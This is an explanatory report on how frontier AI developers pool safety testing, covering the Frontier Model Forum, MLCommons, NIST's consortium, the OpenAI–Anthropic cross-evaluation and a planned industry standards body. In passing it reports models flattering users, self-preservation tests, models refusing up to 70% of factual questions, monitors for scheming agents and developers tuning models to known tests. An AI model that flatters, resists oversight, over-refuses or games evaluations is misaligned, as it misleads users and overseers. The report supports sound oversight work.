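# Shared testing of frontier AI models: who gets access, and what it means for independent auditors

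## What is pooled in frontier-model testing, and who wants access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody asked for. Much of this testing still happens inside the companies (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, November 2026), but developers have begun to pool parts of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and several companies exchange information about attacks and weaknesses. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also hope to launch a joint standards body by early 2027, according to The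 Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Pooled testing is any arrangement in which several developers share test sets, test environments, model access, results or testing rules.

A non-member who wants to check a result by rerunning the test needs both the test, which the consortium controls, and the model, which its developer controls. Permission from one is of limited use without permission from the other.

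### From a chosen risk to a release decision

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a basic evaluation as researchers giving a model a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. Evaluating a frontier model also involves work before and after this step. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, describes its member companies' usual process in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The developer first picks a harm, such as a biological attack, and sets a threshold, which is the level of ability at which a model would substantially help someone to cause that harm. Experts work out which abilities an attacker would need, and testers write tasks to measure them, such as questions about laboratory protocols. The model attempts the tasks and the testers score its answers against a rubric. If the score crosses the threshold, the developer adds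 safeguards, tests whether they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it. Developers may repeat the testing and fixing several times.

A test score can be wrong for mundane reasons. The Forum notes that people who rerun tests often find errors in how the first team ran them, a model that is very sensitive to small changes in wording, or an unnoticed bias in the scoring method. The temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, can also change the result. Even a test that is run correctly can measure the wrong thing. A quiz about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology, and a hacking exercise may measure skill at solving puzzles.

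There are several ways to check a result. One is to rerun the test and see whether the score is the same. Another is to ask whether the test measured the right ability, which requires the questions and scoring rules but not the model. A third is to ask whether the decision to release followed from the score, which requires the developer's thresholds and written reasoning.

None of this would prove a model safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the test settings. Still, Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, considers evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about its models.

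### What developers can share

Test sets are an obvious thing to pool. Writing good questions about virology, for example, requires experts who know both the subject and how to get the best performance out of a model, and such people are scarce. A shared set spares each developer the work of writing its own and makes scores comparable, which they often are not now. Non-members cannot rerun the questions or judge their quality.

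Testers have a good reason to keep some test sets private, or "held-out": if the questions circulate, they may end up in a model's training data, and the score then means little. But developers may still be able to see a set that is hidden from the public. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaws. If a consortium of developers holds the questions, the companies with a motive to do this have access to them, so secrecy is easier to defend when the holder doesn't build models.

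Test environments are harder to build than question lists. To find out whether a model can attack a network, testers need a network for it to attack that is isolated from real ones. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked real targets during tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed secure environments and computing power among the things outside testing still needed. Pooling would let developers build one good environment instead of several poor ones. A non-member has to build its own and pay for the computing time. If it can use only the public product, the developer's usage limits may also leave it with too few runs for a statistically significant result, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous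 Capability Evaluations*.

Developers can also open their models to each other. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran in-house tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested OpenAI's models for flattery of users, self-preservation and willingness to support human misuse, among other things. OpenAI (2025) published its side of the exercise on the same day. The exchange saved work because each company got a second set of tests that a rival had already built. Outsiders could buy access to the same models, but Anthropic's team ran its tests with some of the models' external safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

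This kind of access depends on permission, even between rivals. In the month the results came out, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

Companies can share results and incident reports more easily than models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which member companies tell each other about weaknesses in models, threats, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* mentions collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) among the things members have exchanged. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic,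 Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Through this sharing, a company can learn about an attack that a competitor has already seen without having to discover it independently.

An outsider mainly misses out on knowing where to look. An evaluator who has never heard of a weakness may spend a short test period on something else. The outsider also cannot assume that a public authority has the information. The Frontier Model Forum separates information sharing from incident reporting, which typically runs one way, from companies to an authority, within a set time after an incident. Where developers share early findings with government as information sharing, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes the exchange as voluntary and possibly informal. The full text of the 2025 agreement is not public either, as a forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly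 this problem*, complains, so an outsider cannot look up whether or how the members enforce it.

In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations around the chipmaker Nvidia proposed a wider scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), for confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. The draft would prevent any single vendor from controlling the findings and would allow reusable tests to be published. Published tests could matter a good deal to non-members, though the scheme remains a proposal.

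Developers could also pool the rules by which they recognise an auditor. At present each developer decides for itself whom to trust and on what terms. Common rules would cut the time both sides spend negotiating, and a self-regulatory body like the one described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) could write them for much of the industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for an accreditation programme with several tiers and an "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval. It also describes a saving for customers, who could rely on one shared assessment instead of doing their own.

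An auditor outside the scheme risks losing the work altogether, and anyone without a vote loses influence over what counts as competence or independence. These losses matter more because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement reported in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. NPR quotes an estimate that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide.

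### Access to the tools and access to the models

Checking a developer's test result requires access to both the questions and the model, and a consortium that shares its questions cannot by itself grant access to the model. Suppose a consortium keeps 300 secret questions on virology, and one member announces that its new model answered 58% of them correctly, just under the 60% at which the company's own rules would demand stronger safeguards. A university laboratory in the consortium has all 300 questions, but the developer gives it access only to the public product. When the laboratory tests that product, the safety filters block half the questions, so it learns very little about what the underlying model can do. A non-profit has a contract to test the model before release with the filters off, but it is not a member and has never seen the questions. It can write its own test and form its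 own view of the danger, but it cannot verify the 58% score.

Each has only one of the two kinds of access, and neither can check the announcement. The Frontier Model Forum says that an assessor may need a near-identical version of the model and full records of the procedure, from exact prompts to scoring rubrics, to rerun a test. It admits that this is often difficult. The version matters because developers keep updating their models. Charnock and colleagues argue for stable access, meaning continued use of a model after a newer one has replaced it, partly so that developers cannot publish only their best runs.

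The non-profit's work in the example is still useful because two teams reaching similar conclusions by different methods is better evidence than one team's score. This is the best argument that a members-only test set does limited damage, but it holds only if the outside team gets proper use of the model. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to the Astra model before its release, but received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, states that 20 business days or more are often necessary.

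### Who is asking

An evaluator tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An auditor checks a developer's claims, controls or compliance against a stated standard, with or without testing a model. Suppose a company has promised to limit which employees can copy its model. An auditor could check that promise using access records and staff interviews, and a shared test set would not help. The same organisation can be both an evaluator and an auditor.

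Government institutes test models too. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that the American and British AI safety institutes jointly examined o1 before its release in December 2024. The institutes don't depend on developers' fees, but they too had the model only for a limited period. Academic researchers choose their own questions and expect to publish their findings. They have mostly studied models whose inner workings and data were public, so they have the most to gain if a consortium publishes its tools.

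A paid contractor works to the developer's brief. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "supplementation". A biosecurity specialist might design a test that the company lacks the expertise to design, or extra staff might help during a busy period. This work is useful, but it is not meant to check the company's claims.

Real organisations do not always fit neatly into these categories. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI named four outside assessors in November 2026. METR, an evaluation non-profit, will assess the company's monitoring and its models' alignment (whether they do what their makers intend). Goodfire's role is closer to contracting than to auditing, because it will analyse models during training to help debug them, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish what it finds.

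An assessor's independence depends on more than whether it is paid a fee. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that developers neither own nor govern the evaluator, that they have no other significant business with it, and that no payment depend on the findings. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, so it seems to fail the condition on other business.

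### What access to a model can mean

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a view of some internals, such as the probability of each output word or the model's reasoning traces. White-box access lets the tester inspect or analyse the model's internal activity and its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Outside-the-box access, a term that Casper and colleagues introduced, covers the material around the model: training data, logs, source code and internal documents.

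There is disagreement about how much of this access an audit needs, but some agreement on the minimum. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Casper and colleagues think a rigorous audit needs much more. OpenAI's four assessors may receive source code and training data, which are outside-the-box access, and checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, as each evaluation requires. A checkpoint provides white-box access only if the assessor may inspect the model's internals, not just query it.

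Papers use these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues, who build graded access levels from them, let a black-box tester see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer, while Brundage and colleagues classify that as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box to mean access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records, but not to the model's internals. A developer that says publicly it gave evaluators "grey-box access" could therefore mean, depending on the definition, that they saw inside the model or that they didn't.

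## Existing consortia and their membership rules

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a congressional subcommittee in June, lists the same six members. The Forum is the main standing body through which competing developers exchange information about the risks of their models. Outside evaluators can advise the Forum and receive its grants but can't join.

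The benchmarking consortium MLCommons and a consortium run by the US government both accept organisations that have never built a frontier model. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and no other organisation took part.

### Joining the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three requirements. First, a firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. Second, it needs a track record on safety. It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and have a review process that can delay or stop a release. It must also show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations. Third, it must take part in the Forum's workshops and help fund its safety work for at least three years.

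The first requirement depends on what counts as a frontier model. In the founding announcement, published as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the four companies defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this excludes every model already on the market. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now gives a looser definition, under which a general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous abilities. A model released in December 2026 therefore has to beat only the models in wide use by December 2025, and can still be well behind the current leaders. The Forum chose this wider definition to include more organisations that could contribute to its work.

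The Forum's requirement that members build frontier models and deploy them at scale excludes independent evaluators, so it doesn't need a separate rule against them. METR may know more than some developers about measuring what a model can do on its own, but it can't join because it doesn't build or deploy frontier models at that scale. This is a little inconsistent with the second requirement, that developers support third-party evaluation to become members, when the evaluators themselves can't.

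xAI, the maker of Grok, is not on the Forum's list of members, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts it among the five major American frontier labs.

Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, but its membership page doesn't state how much they are. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue as $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If six members split the 2025 revenue equally, each would pay $500,000, though the real fees may well be unequal. Many non-profit evaluators couldn't afford that much, so changing the capability rule alone might admit very few of them.

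Each member firm has one seat on the Forum's operating board, which oversees the executive director. The directors named in the annual report mostly work on policy or public affairs at their companies, and none comes from an evaluator, a university or a government. In 2023 the founders promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the operating board. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business associations, although it says it does not lobby.

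### What the Forum's members share

Members of the Frontier Model Forum mainly share information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a March 2025 agreement open only to member firms. The Forum had already tried something similar on a smaller scale, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious use of its models.

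A company that receives information under the agreement may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists nine permitted uses. A member may, for example, use a rival's report to improve its own safeguards, detect attackers or design better evaluations. Another permitted use is research that would "enable independent capability and safety evaluations". This suggests shared information could help outside testers, but it is unclear from the published list whether a member could give a rival's jailbreak to an evaluator it had hired.

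In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that it had also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should respond to dual-use prompts (requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes) in biology and cybersecurity, along with datasets for evaluating the responses. These datasets are the closest thing to a shared test set that the Forum has described its members making under the agreement. The Forum said it hoped to share more about them later in the year.

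The Forum says the sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" in its first year, but gives no example that an outsider could check, so it is hard to tell how much difference the sharing has made. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a jailbreak could help attackers. Still, a description of one weakness after it was fixed would be better evidence than a general statement from the body that runs the scheme.

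The Forum intends to let more organisations in. It plans to try sharing information with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and to explore what it could share with governments. It also wants to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish. Evaluators could benefit from these tools, and they might be among the "relevant stakeholders" for whom the Forum may build further channels. But the Forum has not named evaluators as the next group to admit, and outside developers seem likely to get access first.

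### What the Forum offers outsiders

Anyone can read the Forum's published guidance. Outside biosafety experts have attended its bi-monthly meetings on AI and biology, which informed several of its briefs. One of the briefs, from March 2025, proposes three tiers for reporting the results of biology tests. Developers would publish some information, share some only within trusted expert networks, and keep the rest private. An evaluator in a trusted network could then learn more than the public without joining the Forum.

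Outsiders can also comment on some of the Forum's work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for judging how serious a jailbreak is. An assessor scores how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Evaluators who find different jailbreaks could use these scores to compare them. The Forum will accept comments until 21 December 2026 and review them "in consultation with our members". Outside evaluators can therefore suggest changes to the scoring, but they have no say, as members do, in whether the Forum adopts them.

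The founders of the Frontier Model Forum promised a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks that non-members could use directly, and planned "a strong focus initially" on it. The Forum's *Publications* page lists many briefs and reports, including several taxonomies of evaluations and advice on how to run them, but no such library.

Some testing work has gone to outsiders through the AI Safety Fund, a grant programme that the Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies set up with philanthropic donors in late 2023. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second gave more than $5.2 million to 11, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists among the second group SecureBio, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit. Apollo's grant pays for work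 on monitors that check AI agents for scheming without access to the models' internals.

Through the fund, companies helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed. Its 322 questions, some with original photographs and microscope images, test whether a model can give practical help when a virology experiment goes wrong. The dataset is sensitive, but the Forum says it is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on the subject. A second dataset, with about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, was still awaiting a review of its dangers when the Forum published its annual report in December 2025.

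The fund has become less separate from the developers. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described it as "administered independently" by the Meridian Institute. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it would close, and the Forum began to manage the fund itself. The Forum, which developers finance and govern, now awards grants to organisations that may also test those developers' models, as SecureBio did with OpenAI's Astra. An evaluator that depends on such grants has a reason to avoid annoying the companies behind them, and an independent administrator would have weakened that reason. However, philanthropic donors supplied part of the money, and the arrangement doesn't show that a grant has changed anyone's findings.

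### Outside assessment without a shared facility

In its August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum described practices its members had used or considered, but did not set a standard. It left developers to decide when to involve outside assessors and how deeply. The Forum's members often had different aims for these assessments. Assessors who choose their own methods or attack a model's safeguards usually need more time with the model than those who check the developer's tests. The Forum accepts that a version with limited safety training may help these assessors measure the model's underlying abilities.

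The report also sets out what developers expect in return. An assessor should prove it can protect sensitive material before it receives any, and should then get only "the minimum information necessary". The Forum wants to protect training data and model weights in particular. Even an assessor that meets all these expectations has no right to test a member's model unless it reaches an agreement with that developer.

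A shared testing facility would be a secure environment where an approved tester could run the same tests on several companies' models. The Forum has not described such a facility, and its list of publications up to July 2026 includes no announcement of one. In 2025 it left secure testing environments and the accreditation of assessors for further work. In May 2026 it said it wanted to use its information-sharing system to develop, host and distribute more safety tools. That system might eventually hold a common library of tests, but developers would keep their own models.

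### MLCommons and hidden prompts

MLCommons is a non-profit consortium best known for MLPerf, a set of tests that measure how fast computer systems run AI models. Its members include chipmakers, cloud companies, AI developers and universities, and an organisation can join without building a frontier model. Companies pay membership dues. Members and other contributors develop benchmarks in working groups, and a board of directors oversees the consortium. When the founders of the Frontier Model Forum announced it in 2023, they named MLCommons among the existing efforts they hoped to support.

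MLCommons released its safety benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024. The first version had about 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, hate speech and weapons capable of mass casualties. Developers could use half of the prompts for practice, but MLCommons kept the other half hidden for official testing, along with the AI models that grade the answers. MLCommons gives each tested system one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", based mainly on how often it gives unacceptable answers compared with a set of reference models.

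MLCommons doesn't sell the models being tested, though some of its members do. This reduces the risk that a developer will train on the questions. But the official prompts still have to be sent to the model, and a developer that kept them could study them afterwards, so someone has to agree with the developer on what happens to those records.

Outsiders can see MLCommons's grades and download a sample of 1,200 practice prompts. A university that doubts a grade could write similar prompts or check the public sample for poor ones, but it would have to trust MLCommons for the exact result.

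AILuminate is also narrower than most of the tests that frontier developers want to pool. It measures how often a chatbot responds badly to hazardous requests, but not, for instance, whether an AI agent could break into a company's network over several hours. MLCommons can run it without access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off. Its rules are therefore a good example of how to keep test questions secret, but they don't cover how an evaluator would get access to a more dangerous model.

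### The consortium run by NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started its AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including developers, universities, civil-society groups and evaluators such as METR. The Frontier Model Forum joined as a founding member, so its member companies could take part both directly and through the Forum.

Applicants told NIST what they could contribute, such as expertise, data, models or facilities. Those it accepted had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), or a similar contract if the law prevented them from signing one. Under a CRADA, a federal agency can share its staff, equipment and facilities with a partner, but it can't give the partner money. The agreement also covers who owns inventions and how the parties treat confidential information. A small evaluator can join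 by contributing only expertise, but it has to pay its own staff for their work.

NIST directs the consortium and makes the final decisions about its own publications. Members bring expertise to working groups on subjects such as red-teaming (trying to make a system fail) and testing for dangerous capabilities. They help develop the methods from an early stage and have contact with the other members. Outsiders can read the resulting guidance and comment on drafts when NIST invites comments. The Forum has done this, for example in 2024 on NIST's draft guidance about misuse of powerful models.

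Joining doesn't give an evaluator access to anyone's unreleased model. NIST's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, which Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026, are separate and cover testing by the government.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In their 2025 exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided what to test and what to publish. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the same APIs as customers, with some external safeguards relaxed. They didn't exchange model weights or training data.

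Bowman and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's side of the testing, found that o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models, or better, in most of their simulated situations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 worried them more because they were much more likely to help with tasks such as planning an attack or making drugs. Almost every model, including Anthropic's, sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

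In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them. They refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a factual test, which reduced false answers but made the models less useful. They were also somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks.

Rivals have some advantages as testers because they know how to get the most out of a frontier model and have a commercial reason to look hard for faults. But each company knew the other would publish a report on its models, which gave both a reason to be polite. The published results don't show which incentive was stronger, though it is at least reassuring that Anthropic reported a competitor's model doing better than its own.

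An outside evaluator would have needed both companies' in-house tests and the same relaxed safeguards to repeat the whole exercise. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test how other models behave in simulated situations. An evaluator can use it to run tests similar to some of Anthropic's, but the developer of the tested model still decides which safeguards stay on. The exchange also didn't create anything that others could join, so a third company or a non-profit that wanted the same access would have to negotiate it from the beginning.

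### A 2023 plan with evaluators inside

A few months after the Forum's launch, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan et al., 2023) proposed a body in which developers and third-party evaluators would both be members. Most of its authors were academics, but some came from Apollo Research and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. Evaluators therefore helped write the proposal, and some stood to gain from it.

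The authors thought the existing system had too few evaluators and that these were not independent enough. Their list of known third-party evaluators in September 2023 had only six entries, and they could name partner developers for just one, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. They also worried that evaluators would duplicate each other's work, neglect some risks altogether, and fail to share what they learned. Competition could make matters worse if developers preferred the least demanding evaluator.

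If six developers each wanted to work with the same six evaluators, they would need 36 separate agreements. A consortium might reduce that to 12, one between each organisation and the consortium. It would also decide which evaluations were most urgent, assign them to suitable evaluators, accredit those evaluators and help coordinate the response when a test revealed a serious danger. Because the consortium would assign the work, an evaluator's next job would depend less on whether a particular developer had liked its last report.

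In their proposal, Gruetzemacher and colleagues also wanted third-party evaluation at every level, including a model's capabilities and the ways people use it. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind had suggested that developers should do most capability testing, while outside groups concentrated on a model's wider effects on society. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspected that this division could let developers avoid responsibility for the consequences of their systems. The dispute matters for membership because an organisation that studies only a model's social effects has a weaker claim to see a secret test of the model's ability to make weapons.

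Putting evaluators inside a consortium that assigns their work gives developers a single place to apply pressure. If developers provide most of the consortium's money or hold most of its votes, an evaluator may depend on them as much as it would under a private contract. Evaluators would also share confidential information and long working relationships with the companies they test. A promise of independence would not be enough, so the proposal would need rules that prevent the developer being examined from controlling assignments or payments.

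The paper's next steps were to collect comments, do more research, hold workshops, write a final version and then look for funding. No consortium of this kind appears to have followed. Instead, developers organised through the Frontier Model Forum and evaluators through the AI Evaluator Forum. The planned standards authority is also starting with developers, since The Information reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing it on their own.

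### Choosing members by what they build or what they know

| | Who may join | Cost | Who decides | What is pooled | What members get | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Firms able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale | Fees for at least three years | Board with one seat per member | Reports of weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities; some test data | Other members' information, for safety uses only | Publications, grants and some chances to comment |
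| MLCommons (AILuminate) | Companies, universities and others | Dues for companies | Board and working groups | Work on benchmarks | A part in designing tests | Grades and sample prompts |
| NIST consortium | Organisations with relevant expertise | Staff time and other contributions | NIST | Expertise and research | A part in working groups | Guidance and public drafts |
| OpenAI–Anthropic exercise | Only the two companies | Their own staff and computing | Each company separately | Tests and access to public models | Results from a rival's tests | Published findings |
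| 2023 proposal | Developers and evaluators | Funding never secured | Intended as a joint body | Evaluation work and knowledge | Coordinated assignments and accreditation | Intended to include common standards |

The Frontier Model Forum selects members by their ability to build or deploy frontier models, so it excludes evaluators. NIST selects members by what they can contribute, which lets evaluators in. The Forum's rule helps when members share jailbreaks, because the companies warned can fix their models and a small group is less likely to leak the warning. The rule is much harder to justify when members share a test set or write standards for auditors. The ability to build a frontier model is weak evidence of the ability to spot a bad virology question, and developers have a stake in how strict auditors must be.

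Admission by expertise is harder to administer because somebody has to decide who is expert enough and who can keep a secret, and developers could use either criterion to exclude a critic. Some purposes don't require full membership. Qualified researchers can get SecureBio's virology test without belonging to any consortium, and a developers' group could offer its own test sets on similar terms while sharing its reports of live attacks only with members.

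## The planned industry standards authority and the certification of auditors

The Frontier Model Forum lets each member choose its own outside testers, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body whose work would include setting qualifications for auditors across the industry. It is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). As of 4 December 2026, the three companies do not appear to have published a charter, membership rules or criteria for auditors. Most of what outsiders know about SAFA comes from press reports that rely on unnamed sources.

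### How the plan lost its federal supervisor

In June 2026 Google proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, described it as an independent, industry-backed organisation that could set safety standards for the most advanced models and "verify independent, voluntary audits". A federal agency would supervise the organisation, and developers could decline to be audited. Frazier and Walker (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, compare this arrangement to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms.

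Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy summarise it in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Companies would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved itself. According to The Straits Times, Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money because the body would need to attract top technical staff and pay for computing power.

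The idea soon had support inside the government. Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, would oversee the new body. Fortune (2026) noted that even David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar and a frequent opponent of tech regulation, preferred the idea to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

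Then the White House plan stalled. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in the Chinese-language *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. These explanations are compatible, but both come from the same report by The Information, so they don't confirm each other.

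Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been holding working-group meetings since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would welcome a federal framework but the leading laboratories had to set up a standards body even without government support. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with the other two companies. On 24 September The Information reported that the three were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

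Google's June proposal and Hassabis's essay both relied on a federal supervisor. The September plan keeps the industry body and drops the supervisor.

### What SAFA would do

According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also spell out how developers should keep the safety promises they have already made, and set up a system to qualify independent auditors. Stan adds that the reports don't describe any enforcement powers.

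As of September, the working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. If SAFA both tested models and certified auditors, it would be deciding which auditors could compete with it.

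The possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who leads METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano both know model testing well, but either could face a conflict of interest. METR is due to assess OpenAI, and a rival evaluator might reasonably object if Barnes advised on that rival's application. SAFA could require advisers to recuse themselves from such decisions, but with so few experts in the field, it might have to do so often.

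Membership was also undecided. SAFA would define which models need evaluation, and the working group did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round. If their models later became capable enough, these developers could still be subject to standards that other companies had already written. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere has a commercial interest because it competes with them, but it is right that who writes the rules matters.

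A news aggregator reported in early October that SAFA had formally launched, with membership criteria and founding supporters. None of the three companies appears to have announced the launch, so it remains unconfirmed. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August but remains chair of Google DeepMind. He plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

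### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means that its industry funds it and helps run it under the supervision of a government agency. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, explains this system and argues for a similar one for AI.

A brokerage firm has to join FINRA before it can trade securities, and it can't choose a more lenient organisation instead. FINRA's more than 3,000 member firms pay the fees that fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

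FINRA writes detailed rules for these firms on matters such as record-keeping, fraud and the supervision of employees. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it. The public then has 60 days to comment, and the SEC can reverse the change during that time. A major revision needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them.

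FINRA's staff monitor and examine the firms and investigate suspected violations. If they find one, FINRA can fine the firm, make it compensate customers, suspend it or permanently expel it. Because only members can trade, expulsion puts a firm out of the brokerage business. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Public governors outnumber industry governors 12 to 10 on FINRA's board, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a member firm.

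A purely voluntary AI body could copy FINRA's committees and rulebook, but it would lack most of the powers that make firms obey them.

| | FINRA | A purely voluntary AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Brokerage firms must join | Developers can stay out or leave |
| Fees | Firms must pay | Members pay for as long as they stay |
| Rules | Bind members by law, under SEC control | Bind members only by agreement |
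| Examination | Staff can examine every member | Staff see what members have agreed to show |
| Expulsion | Ends a firm's brokerage business | Ends membership and may harm a developer's reputation |
| Supervision | The SEC and the courts can overrule decisions | No public supervisor |

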